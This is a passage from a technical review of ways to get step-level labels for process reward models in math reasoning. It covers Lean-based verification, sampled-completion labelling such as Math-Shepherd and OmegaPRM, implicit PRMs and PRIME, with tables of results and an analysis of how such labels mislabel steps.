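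Whether a step was proved only weakly predicted whether the solution would succeed. Proved steps came from solutions with the right final answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% for steps whose proofs failed. Some overlap is expected, since a wrong solution usually contains several valid steps. Still, labelling every unproved step "incorrect" would penalise a great deal of sound reasoning.

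Liu's team therefore scores whole solutions. A very small neural network maps the sequence of states to a score between 0 and 1. The team trained it on about 2,000 solutions, each labelled by whether its final answer was right, so it is in effect an ORM that works from four symbols instead of the text. The team combines this score with that of an existing PRM in a weighted product, so a low score from either one pulls the result down. They expected the two to complement each other because the formal check evaluates whether a step already taken was sound, while the PRM estimates whether the solution will succeed.

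The team tested the method by choosing the best of five solutions. These are the percentages of MATH-500 problems solved:

| Selection method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 49.1 | 26.1 | 76.9 | 40.8 |
| Majority vote | 50.5 | 24.8 | 78.9 | 39.3 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 58.1 | 34.7 | 79.8 | 49.7 |
| Formal states only | 55.1 | 33.0 | 78.9 | 48.2 |
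| Safe (formal states and PRM) | 60.0 | 36.3 | 80.4 | 52.4 |
| Perfect selection | 70.8 | 48.9 | 87.8 | 62.6 |

The formal states carry information, since they beat majority voting for three of the four models and tie with it for GPT-4o. But they do worse than the PRM alone, and adding them to a PRM gains only 0.6 to 2.7 points over Math-Shepherd. The gain is 0.2 to 1.0 points on GSM8K and 0.4 to 3.0 on CollegeMath, a set of college-level problems. Some of the gain probably comes from averaging out the errors of two different scorers. Combining Math-Shepherd with an ordinary ORM brought Llama 3.1 to 59.6%, almost the same as Safe's 60.0%. The formal evidence helped DeepSeek-Math more, which reached 52.4% with Safe and 50.1% with the ORM combination.

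Safe makes about one translation attempt and seven proof attempts per step. Lowering the limit from 16 proof attempts to 8 cuts the average to 2.7 and still proves over 80% of the statements. The paper estimates that the method needs four to eight times as many model queries as a PRM. It also concedes that translation and proving errors prevent the method from giving each step a precise reward, which process supervision requires.

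### Checking the translation and trying to disprove the step

*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks important steps while a model is still solving the problem, and uses two additions that make a formal verdict more informative.

The first addition checks the translation into Lean. After the Lean statement compiles, a model translates it back into English and compares the result with the original step. If the two differ, the system tries again, up to four times. The second addition has the prover work on the statement and its negation in parallel, so the result is a proof, a disproof or no verdict. For the flawed step 4, it could disprove the claim by substituting x = 14. The system also stores the steps it has proved and supplies the relevant ones as premises for later steps. It never stores unproved steps, which reduces the risk of contradictory premises.

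Checking during the solution helped most on hard problems. With one attempt per problem, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 95.8% to 98.4% on MATH-500, from 50.0% to 70.0% on the 2025 AIME (a US competition exam) and from 25.6% to 33.6% on HARDMath2, the hardest set in the study. An updated Safe, which used the same translator and prover as HERMES to choose among five solutions, reached 60.0% on AIME and 30.3% on HARDMath2. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the lead over Safe there is three problems. All methods were limited to 8,192 tokens per problem, which probably lowered the scores of models that reason at length.

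In a test with DeepSeek-V3.1 on HARDMath2, extra translation attempts raised accuracy more than extra proof attempts did. Increasing translation attempts from one to four, with proof attempts fixed at four, raised accuracy from 16.6% to 30.3%. Increasing proof attempts from one to four, with translation attempts fixed at four, raised it from 23.7% to 30.3%.

When people audited a sample of the translated steps, they found 86% faithful on MATH and 80% on AIME. The prover proved 87% of the translated steps on MATH and 76% on AIME. Geometry was the most common subject among the steps it could neither prove nor disprove. Mathlib has only about 5,800 entries on geometry, compared with more than 56,000 on algebra.

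Translating back is a useful filter, but it again relies on a language model as the judge, this time of whether two English versions agree in meaning instead of whether a step is true. HERMES also leaves most steps unchecked. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose which steps to check, and called the checker 5.5 times per MATH problem and 10.4 times per AIME problem.

### How accurate translation is now

Wu's team counts a translation as correct only if it compiles and means the same as the original. Because the second condition is hard to test automatically, they compare the model's statement with one written by a person and accept it only if Lean can derive each from the other. This test doesn't rely on a model to judge meaning, but it can reject correct translations when the automatic search misses a proof of equivalence, so it undercounts them.

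The newest results are from *FORMALTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 143 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. The best model, Claude Opus 5, translated 11.2% of them correctly into Lean, and GPT-5.6 Sol translated 10.5%. Claude Opus 5 proved 28.7% when given the formal statements. Translation and proof rates measure different things, but these results suggest that stating a research result in Lean is at least as hard for these models as proving it.

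| Work | Material | Test of meaning | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Steps from MATH solutions | GPT-4o-mini's judgement | 80.9% of those that compiled, 57% of all steps |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Selected steps from MATH and AIME solutions | Human audit | 86% and 80% of those audited |
| Wu and colleagues | Problem statements in two benchmarks | Equivalence to a human version | 40.5% and 26.7% |
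| Wang and colleagues | Research theorems | Equivalence to a human version | 11.2% |

Process supervision mostly needs translations of single steps, so the first two rows are the most relevant. Research theorems, unlike lines of school algebra, depend on definitions introduced in the paper itself. But even 86% is low for labelling whole solutions. If errors were independent, every step of a ten-step solution would have a faithful translation only 22% of the time.

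### What 17 million lines of Lean change

Low scores on translation benchmarks seem at odds with what AI achieved in Lean during 2026. Human experts needed about 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Hales compares this with Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, which produced 13 million lines in 11 days. Individual mathematicians can now formalize proofs with AI too, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

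The most striking case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's AI, Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved exactly the intended statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. One of these checkers took less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

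A 76,000-line version, less than half a percent as long as the original, followed on 25 November. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) documents successful checks of both versions.

These results show that AI can formalize extremely long arguments, so two of the obstacles above now matter less. A model can formalize a sentence that relies on hundreds of unstated lemmas, and it can write many of the missing definitions itself. Failed proofs also become more informative as provers improve. If a prover this strong can't justify a line of algebra, the line or its translation is probably wrong.

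The amount of computation remains a problem at the scale of training. One pass of the procedure that Uesato and colleagues used for grade-school arithmetic requires about four million step scores. Safe makes eight model calls per step, so it would need about 32 million calls. This is far cheaper than paying experts, but a PRM needs only one call per score. Long formal proofs can also take a lot of memory to check. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory while compiling the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

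Faithful translation is the larger obstacle, and the Riemann proof largely avoided it. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Once people trusted that statement, the intermediate lemmas only had to lead to the conclusion and didn't have to match English sentences. Step labelling needs a faithful statement for every step, so a dataset the size of PRM800K would need 800,000 of them. A model that repairs a mistake while formalizing an argument helps to prove the theorem, but in step labelling the same repair hides the error that the label should record. FoVer, by Kamoi and colleagues, and the later system LeanPRM get around this by not translating finished prose.

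A certified formal proof also does not validate a prose version of the same argument. For example, the Lean certificate for the Riemann proof does not label any sentence as correct or incorrect in Rubinstein's 265-page draft explanation for human readers. The draft is unfinished, and it reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses without proving any of them outright.

When AI also writes the definitions, people have even more to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential code in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large-scale formalization but warn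 that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

Outside mathematics, the premises are often in doubt. A solver can confirm that a diagnosis follows from a medical rule and a list of symptoms, but not that the rule is correct or that the patient has those symptoms.

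## Labels computed from final answers: sampled completions and cheaper variants

Most mathematics problems in training sets have a known final answer, which is enough to label every step of a solution without an expert or a translation into Lean. The usual method is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. Because the count measures how reachable the answer is from that step, the label can be wrong about whether the step is valid. Other methods use less compute by skipping the sampling and taking step scores from a model that has learned only from final answers.

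### Completing the solution from every step

The best-known version is Math-Shepherd, by Wang and colleagues. It needs a problem with a reference answer a*, a model-written solution, and a completer, which is a language model that continues partial solutions. To label step i, a program does the following:

1. It cuts the solution after step i and discards the rest.
2. It has the completer continue from there to a final answer N times, with some randomness so that the completions differ.
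3. It compares the N final answers, a₁ to a_N, with a*.
4. It computes a hard or a soft label from the matches.

The formulas are:

hard label: yᵢ = 1 if aⱼ = a* for at least one j, and 0 otherwise

soft label: yᵢ = (number of completions with aⱼ = a*) / N

In the fraction problem, a* is 14. Suppose seven of eight completions from the sound step 4 reach 14. The hard label is then 1 and the soft label is 0.875. Now suppose one of eight completions from the flawed step 4 corrects the slip and reaches 14, while the other seven end at 7. The soft label falls to 0.125, but the hard label is still 1.

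To build their dataset, Wang's team sampled 15 solutions to each GSM8K and MATH training problem from each of several small models. Removing duplicates left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The completer was LLemma-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with N = 8. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) report in *From Static to Dynamic* that the average solution has six to seven steps, so labelling the dataset took more than 20 million completions. The team trained its PRMs on the hard labels, mainly for convenience, since a language model can learn a yes-or-no label as an ordinary next token.

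To check the labels, the researchers annotated 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer with N = 4 matched 86% of the human labels. Older automatic methods, which compare the text or numbers of a step with those in a reference solution, matched between 61% and 76%. Raising N further made the hard labels less accurate, because a faulty step had more chances to be followed by a correct final answer. The soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as N increased, but PRMs trained on either kind performed about equally well.

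The 86% probably overstates the quality of the training labels. A completer a tenth of the size produced those labels, and more than half of the solutions were to the harder MATH problems. With a sample of 160, the figure also has a margin of error of about five points either way. The completer did much better on questions that were in its training data. When the team removed the test questions from that data, the labels matched the human ones much less closely, which is a drawback for labelling solutions to new problems.

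The main test was choosing the best of 256 solutions. These are the percentages of problems solved, with MATH represented by a 500-problem subset:

| Model and test | Majority vote | ORM | Math-Shepherd | Math-Shepherd with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B, GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| LLemma-34B, GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-67B, GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 92.5 |
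| LLaMA2-70B, MATH | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 | 45.2 |
| LLemma-34B, MATH | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B, MATH | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 48.1 |

The PRM led the ORM by about a point on easy problems and by 1.7 to 4.1 points on harder ones. The absolute scores date from 2023, but this pattern fits what Lightman's team had found with human labels.

On MATH, a PRM trained on the automatic labels beat one trained on PRM800K. This doesn't show that the automatic labels were better than human ones, because, as the researchers point out, their dataset was four times larger, and PRM800K contains GPT-4 solutions, which differ from the LLaMA solutions in the test.

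Reinforcement learning with step rewards raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while ORM rewards raised it to 31.3%. After this training, the PRM was less useful for choosing among the model's solutions. It had solved 37.3% of MATH problems before, against 35.1% for majority voting, but afterwards it solved 41.1% and voting solved 42.3%. The team attributes this to the original PRM being too weak to supervise the improved model.

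### Finding the first error by binary search

Under the first-error convention, not every step of a flawed solution needs to be tested. OmegaPRM, the method in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), uses this to cut the number of completions. It takes a solution with a wrong final answer and samples completions from its midpoint. If any of them reaches the reference answer, the first error must be in the second half. If none does, it is probably in the first half. OmegaPRM then repeats the test on that half.

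Suppose a 16-step solution first goes wrong at step 7, and each check uses eight completions:

| Check after step | Any correct completions? | Possible locations of the first error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | no | steps 1 to 8 |
| 4 | yes | steps 5 to 8 |
| 6 | yes | steps 7 and 8 |
| 7 | no | step 7 |

Four checks take 32 completions, while labelling all 16 steps takes 128. With k completions per check, searching a solution of M steps takes about k log₂ M completions instead of kM, so the reduction grows with the number of steps. A 64-step solution needs 48 completions instead of 512. The calculation assumes that every check is right. If one completion from step 8 had reached the correct answer by chance, the search would have moved to the second half and missed the error in the first.

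OmegaPRM defines steps by length rather than by line breaks. It aims to divide a solution into 16 pieces, so it stops searching when a piece is shorter than a sixteenth of the average solution length. A piece may begin or end mid-sentence. The team's reason was that many steps in Math-Shepherd were not coherent units either.

The second saving comes from reusing the completions. Math-Shepherd uses each one only to check its final answer. OmegaPRM stores them in a tree whose root is the problem. Each node holds a partial solution and the share c of completions from it that reached the right answer. In the example, suppose five of the eight completions after step 4 were right. Each of the three wrong ones is a new flawed solution that shares its first four steps with the original, and the program can search it for a different error without writing another solution from scratch.

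A tree soon contains far more wrong completions than anyone needs, so the program ranks them. Part of the ranking score is

Q = α^(1 − c) · β^(length / L)

with α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and L = 500 tokens. For a wrong completion of 500 tokens, Q is 0.83 if seven of the eight completions from its starting point succeeded, and 0.49 if only one did. The formula thus favours failures where the model usually succeeds, and it slightly penalises long ones. Luo's team took the idea from the convincing wrong solutions that Lightman and colleagues had picked out for their labellers. A second term in the ranking gives a bonus to nodes that the program has rarely visited, so that it doesn't keep returning to the same part of the tree.

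The team used the 12,000 MATH training problems, dropped those that were too easy or too hard for the model, and allowed up to 100 searches per problem. With the same amount of computation, labelling every step produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, 75 times as many. The team randomly sampled 1.5 million of these step labels for its training set, almost twice as many as in PRM800K. Binary search explains only part of the 75-fold gain, because it reduces the computation needed to label a 16-step solution only about fourfold. The rest must come from reusing completions or from differences in what counted as a label.

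The effect on accuracy was much smaller. With 64 solutions per problem and each vote weighted by the PRM's score, Gemini Pro solved 69.4% of the MATH subset. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement from 51%, the model's accuracy with a single solution, but unweighted voting alone reached 67.2%. Weighting votes with a PRM trained on PRM800K gave 67.6%, and a PRM trained on labels that the team made by the Math-Shepherd procedure did not improve on unweighted voting. Gemma 2 27B solved 54.7% with unweighted voting, 57.2% with votes weighted by the PRM800K-trained model, and 58.2% with votes weighted by OmegaPRM.

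Soft labels also worked better here. In a small test, a PRM trained on them classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. Luo and colleagues mention a related method, MiPS, which also samples completions from every step but trains on soft labels.

### Using fewer completions on clear cases

Later work has concentrated on the number of completions per check. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, measured the savings by labelling the same 800 wrong solutions in three ways:

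| Method | Steps checked | Completions | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in order, 48 completions each | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Binary search, 48 completions each | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| Adaptive binary search, 16 to 72 completions each | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

Plain binary search used 36% fewer completions than checking steps in order, a much smaller saving than the 75% in the 16-step example. The solutions averaged ten steps, and the in-order method checked about five of them per solution, presumably because it could stop once it found an error. It therefore needed fewer completions than labelling every step, which left less for binary search to save.

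The adaptive method, EpicPRM, adjusts the starting point of the search to the problem's difficulty, because in a sample of 22,000 wrong solutions the first mistake tended to come earlier when the problem was harder. This reduced the number of checks by only 3%. Most of the extra saving came from setting the number of completions separately for each problem. The completers first try to solve the problem from the beginning, starting with 16 attempts and adding more until at least ten are right. Easy problems reach ten quickly, so the program doesn't run 48 completions for each of their steps.

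EpicPRM also labels steps differently. It divides the success rate after a step by the success rate from the bare problem, and marks the step incorrect if the ratio is 0.5 or less. For instance, if the completers solve a problem 60% of the time from the start but only 24% of the time after step 4, the ratio is 0.4 and the step is marked incorrect, whereas a hard label would mark it correct. The actual calculation weights completions by their probability under the completer and averages over two completers, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B.

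Sun, Du and colleagues produced 50,000 labels this way in about 260 hours on four A100 processors. That is roughly 75 seconds of processor time per label, compared with the 44 seconds LSR-Ben's annotators spent on a step. But processor time is cheaper and much easier to buy in bulk.

The team then trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on three sets of labels. When the resulting PRMs chose among 128 solutions by Gemma 2 9B to each MATH problem, accuracy was 61.8% with the 50,000 new labels, 62.2% with PRM800K and 55.8% with Math-Shepherd. PRM800K's human labels had a clearer advantage in finding errors, with an average F1 on ProcessBench of 41.1, compared with 35.5 for the new labels and 26.6 for Math-Shepherd.

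Ma and colleagues adjust the number of completions at each step. The reasoning is statistical. If the true success rate after a step is c, an estimate from N completions has a standard error of

√(c(1 − c) / N)

With 16 completions, the standard error of a step's estimated success rate is 0.125 when the true rate c is 0.5, but only about 0.05 when c is 0.05 or 0.95. A fixed number of completions therefore gives more precision than necessary on clear steps and too little on uncertain ones. Adaptive Monte Carlo Search starts with six completions and sorts them into three groups by length and by how confident the model was. It then samples more from whichever group is most uncertain, up to a total of 32. In the finished dataset, steps with success rates between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 completions on average, and those below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven. Compared with a fixed 16, the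 method uses less than half as many completions on clear steps and a quarter more on the most uncertain ones.

The resulting 200,000 examples gave a modest improvement. In best-of-N selection with the model GLM-4-9B, the new PRM averaged 31.7% over four test sets, compared with 30.9% for a PRM of the same family trained on PRM800K. The paper says the training problems came from GSM8K and from the same 500 MATH problems that the team used for testing, so the MATH part of that average may be too high. The new PRM led by 0.2 points on Omni-MATH.

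### Step scores from an outcome verifier

Even the most efficient of these methods requires generating new text for each step it checks. Uesato and colleagues' ORM had already matched human step labels surprisingly well, which suggested a way to avoid this. *AutoPSV* (Lu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) turned a similar observation into a labelling method.

A verifier is first trained on whole solutions, each labelled y = 1 if its final answer is right and y = 0 if it is wrong. After every step, the verifier outputs a number f, and training minimises (f − y)². For a given partial solution, the average squared error is lowest when f equals the average of y, which is the share of solutions with that beginning that end in the right answer. A soft label estimates the same share. But the verifier rarely sees the same beginning twice, so it has to generalise from similar ones instead of counting right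 answers.

AutoPSV then looks for sudden drops. It computes the relative change from one step to the next,

Δ = (fₜ₊₁ − fₜ) / fₜ

and labels the later step incorrect if Δ is at or below a threshold such as −0.5. Every step after that counts as incorrect too. If the verifier gives 0.88 after step 3 of the flawed fraction solution and 0.30 after step 4, Δ is −0.66 and step 4 fails. Using relative changes means that one threshold can serve for both easy problems, where f starts high, and hard ones, where it starts low.

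To test the idea, Lu and colleagues collected calculation errors in which the two sides of an equation don't match. At a threshold of −0.5, AutoPSV had a precision of 0.85 (the share of its alarms that were real errors) and a recall of 0.90 (the share of real errors it caught). At −0.9, precision rose to 0.94 and recall fell to 0.80. These figures are good, but a calculator could find the same errors, so they are weak evidence that AutoPSV can catch mistakes in reasoning. Its practical advantage is that a trained verifier can label solutions to problems whose answers nobody knows, which Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM cannot do.

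*FreePRM* (2025) goes further and uses no intermediate verifier. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), it bases provisional step labels on whether the final answer is correct. Sound steps in failed solutions therefore get wrong labels. To allow for this, the PRM divides its probability for each step among right, wrong and a buffer. Training sometimes adds the buffer's share to whichever of right or wrong matches the provisional label, with a probability equal to that share.

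For example, a model might assign a sound step in a failed solution probabilities of 0.6 for right, 0.1 for wrong and 0.3 for the buffer. If the provisional label is "incorrect", the ordinary loss is −log 0.1, or 2.3. When training adds the buffer's probability to that of "incorrect", the loss is −log 0.4, or 0.9. On average the loss is 1.9, so a prediction that conflicts with a doubtful label is penalized less.

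### The implicit process reward model

A third approach gets step scores by changing only the formula for an ORM's output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start with two language models. One is a reference model, which stays fixed, and the other usually begins as a copy of it and then goes through training. They define the reward for a complete solution y as

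r(y) = β log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to the solution, π₀(y) is the probability from the reference model, and β is a constant, set to 0.05 in their experiments. Training is the same as for any ORM. It raises r(y) for solutions with the right final answer and lowers it for the others.

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive parts. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the reward for the solution splits into one term per step:

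r(y) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where rₜ = β log [π(sₜ | P, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) / π₀(sₜ | P, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)]

These terms are the step scores. Suppose the reference model gives the flawed version of step 4 a probability of 0.02 and the trained model gives it 0.0001. The ratio is 0.005, its logarithm is −5.3, and the step's score is −0.26. If the sound version has a probability of 0.60 under the reference model and 0.75 under the trained model, its score is +0.01. The same formula can also score each token.

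Any sum can be split up, so the terms need some further justification as judgments of steps. Let qₜ = r₁ + … + rₜ be the partial sum, h the solution up to step t, and z one of the ways to finish it. Now average exp(r(y)/β), which is just π(y)/π₀(y), over all the endings that the reference model might write:

Σ_z π₀(z | h) · [π(h) π(z | h)] / [π₀(h) π₀(z | h)] = [π(h) / π₀(h)] · Σ_z π(z | h) = π(h) / π₀(h) = exp(qₜ / β)

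The reference model's probabilities for the endings cancel, and the trained model's probabilities for all endings add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

qₜ = β log E[exp(r(y) / β)]

So the partial sum is a kind of average of the rewards that solutions would receive if the reference model finished them from step t. Math-Shepherd estimates such an average by sampling completions, while here it can be computed directly from the probabilities. The step score rₜ is the change in that average when step t is added.

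Yuan and colleagues describe the form of the reward as their only assumption. The proof requires no other, so it holds for any two language models, including untrained ones. But the reward it averages is the model's own, and whether that reward predicts correct answers depends on the training. The step scores are useful only if the trained model can tell right solutions from wrong ones, even when they have endings it has never seen.

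The team also proves that qₜ lies between the mean of the rewards, which corresponds to a soft label, and their maximum, which corresponds to a hard one. As β grows, qₜ moves from the maximum towards the mean. For example, if half the endings have a reward of 0.1 and half a reward of 0, the mean is 0.05, the maximum is 0.1, and the formula with β = 0.05 gives 0.07. The team argues that a value between the two should make the scores more accurate, since hard labels tend to be too generous and soft labels too harsh. That is plausible but doesn't follow from the proof, because the mean and the maximum also come from the model's own reward.

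The formula also limits how large the rewards can be. At the start of a solution q is 0, so exp(r(y)/β) must average exactly 1 over everything the reference model might write. If half of the model's solutions are correct and all get the same reward, that reward cannot exceed β log 2, or 0.035. The scores can still rank solutions, but they are not probabilities of being correct.

For the experiments, the team sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems from Llama 3.1 8B and trained the same model on them. They then chose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from three different models, scoring each solution by its worst step. These are the average percentages of MATH problems solved:

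| Reward model | Average |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B's own probabilities, no reward training | 45.8 |
| AutoPSV, rerun on the same data | 45.7 |
| Math-Shepherd, rerun on the same data | 47.8 |
| Implicit PRM, trained on single solutions (cross-entropy loss) | 48.4 |
| Implicit PRM, trained on pairs of a right and a wrong solution (DPO) | 50.4 |

The best version beat Math-Shepherd by 2.6 points and the cross-entropy version by 0.6, while a fourth training method, KTO, scored 45.7, below Math-Shepherd. The first row shows how well an ordinary chat model does without any of this training. The strongest argument for the implicit PRM is therefore that it needs less computation. Labelling a ten-step solution with eight completions per step requires generating 80 completions, and the implicit PRM needs none. Counting both data collection and training, Math-Shepherd took about 39 times as much computation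 as the cross-entropy version.

Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels in a second round of training made no difference (49.2% compared with 49.3%). The researchers warn against concluding that step labels are useless, since these labels were noisy and a better training method might have made more use of them.

Scoring requires running two models instead of one, which made the whole selection process about 50% slower when the model writing the solutions was small and 10% slower when it had 70 billion parameters. One of the two, the reference model, could often be left out with little or no loss of accuracy. DPO training also made the model much worse at solving problems. Llama 3.1 8B answered 45.2% of the MATH problems correctly before training and 25.8% after it, so it was useful only as a scorer.

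### Updating the scores during reinforcement learning

Math-Shepherd's PRM lost its advantage over voting once reinforcement learning had changed the model it was scoring. Repeatedly retraining the PRM on the model's latest solutions could fix this, but would require new step labels in every round. An implicit PRM needs only the final answers, which the training program already checks. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in a training method called PRIME.

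PRIME starts with three copies of one model. The first copy writes solutions, the second becomes the implicit PRM, and the third stays fixed as the reference. In each round, the first copy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the final answers. For coding problems, the program runs tests and records the share that pass. PRIME then drops problems that were too easy or too hard, since a problem with four right or four wrong answers has no right and wrong solutions to compare. The PRM scores every token of the remaining solutions and is trained on the same solutions, using only their outcomes. The first copy then learns from both the token scores and the outcomes.

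The training signal for token t of a solution, known as its advantage, has a process part and an outcome part:

Aₜ = Σ_{u ≥ t} (r_u − r̄) + (o − ō)

Here r_u is the implicit reward for token u, and o is the outcome of the solution. The averages r̄ and ō come from the other solutions to the same problem. The full formula can also give less weight to rewards further in the future. If one of four solutions is right, the outcome part is 1 for every token of that solution and −1/3 for every token of the others. The process part varies within a solution, so tokens followed by low rewards are reinforced less than tokens followed by high ones.

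The team compared PRIME with the same training on outcomes alone, starting from a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had already had some fine-tuning. The average in the last column covers five mathematics and two coding benchmarks:

| Training | Rounds | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 66.2 | 3.3 | 28.8 |
| Outcome rewards only | 240 | 73.2 | 20.0 | 36.9 |
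| PRIME | 240 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 41.0 |
| PRIME | 592 | 79.2 | 26.7 | 43.9 |

PRIME reached the same training reward as the outcome-only run in 40% as many rounds. Each round took 680 seconds instead of 531 because updating the PRM took extra time, but PRIME was about twice as fast overall. It still led by 3.7% after a longer run of 800 rounds, and by 4.4% with 16 solutions per problem. It also improved three other reinforcement-learning algorithms.

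Updating the PRM was essential. Cui and colleagues trained another implicit PRM in advance on 500,000 additional examples and kept it fixed. At first it was good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but its accuracy fell steadily as the model's solutions changed. PRMs that learned during the run became more accurate. The best results came from the PRM that began as a plain copy of the model and initially gave every token a reward of zero. The researchers suspect it did better than the pre-trained one because it learned only from the solutions it had to score.

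This saves a stage of data collection. The model page for the finished model, *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME*, lists no separate data for training a reward model, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct used 618,000 examples to train one. On the five mathematics benchmarks, the PRIME model averaged 48.9% and the Qwen model 43.8%.

PRIME gets all its information about the steps from the final answers. Its advantage comes from spreading that information over the tokens, which evidently makes learning faster. The experiments measured only final answers and passed tests, so they don't show whether the rewards identify the steps that are actually wrong. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that token-level implicit rewards fit their training data as well as an ordinary PRM does but often generalise poorly. It attributes the poor generalisation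 to noise from dividing one outcome among many tokens.

One response is to score larger units. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) gives a reward to each action of an AI agent, such as a click on a shopping site, and learns from pairs of attempts at the same task. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) aims to make the rewards reflect the quality of individual steps more accurately while keeping the low cost and continual updating.

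## What labels from final answers measure, and where they go wrong

A label from sampled completions records how often one particular model reaches the right answer after a given step. On easy problems, this rate is a good indicator of whether the step is valid. It is less reliable on harder problems, where PRMs trained on such labels miss many errors and reject a lot of sound reasoning. How much this matters depends on the PRM's purpose, since a search program may only need it to identify the partial solution most likely to succeed.

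### Two ways to mislabel a step

As the fraction problem showed, step 4 gets a hard label of "correct" if even one of eight completions repairs the false equation 5x = 6x − 7. The opposite error can occur when the completer is weak. For example, it might continue from the valid version, 5x = 6x − 14, and make a sign error that gives x = −14. If all eight completions reach wrong answers, the valid step gets the label "incorrect".

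Let c be the chance that one completion reaches the right answer. A hard label from N completions is "incorrect" only if all of them fail, which has probability (1 − c)ᴺ. On a hard problem, a completer might succeed only 10% of the time even after a valid step. With eight completions, it fails every time with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. Now take an invalid step that the completer repairs 5% of the time. The chance of at least one repair in eight attempts is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Changing the number of completions reduces one error and increases the other:

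| Completions per step | Valid step (c = 10%) labelled incorrect | Invalid step (c = 5%) labelled correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 19% |
| 8 | 43% | 34% |
| 16 | 19% | 56% |
| 32 | 3% | 81% |

Soft labels avoid this trade-off. With enough completions, these two steps would get labels of 0.10 and 0.05, which are accurate success rates but barely distinguish the valid step from the invalid one. An invalid step in an easier problem could get a higher label than either.

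The errors also add up over a solution. Suppose the completer's success rate after each step of a correct five-step solution is 10%, 20%, 40%, 70% and 95%. With eight completions per step, all five steps get the label "correct" only 47% of the time. Most of the risk comes from the early steps, where the completer still has most of the problem to solve.

These labels are often wrong on competition problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* found that hard labels from seven completers matched human labels on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps in part of PRM800K's test set. Wang and colleagues had measured 86%, but on grade-school problems. Larger completers did no better. Labels from a 32-billion-parameter model matched the human labels on 63.1% of steps, compared with 65.5% and 66.5% for two 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics models. A stronger model reaches the correct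 answer more often after valid steps, but it also recovers from more of the invalid ones.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, had four completers label the solutions in ProcessBench and compared the first error each completer found with the one experts marked. Completers placed the error too early mostly on problems they could rarely solve themselves. The stronger Qwen model tended to place it too late on problems it usually solved, because it could work around the mistake for a step or two. Llama's late placements were spread more evenly over easy and hard problems.

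PRMs learn both errors in training. In one example from the noise-aware study, a solution includes the false claim that 481 is prime (it equals 13 × 37). A PRM trained on plain completion labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100. In another example, it gave only 40.3 to a step that correctly converted 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10.

### The Qwen team's comparison

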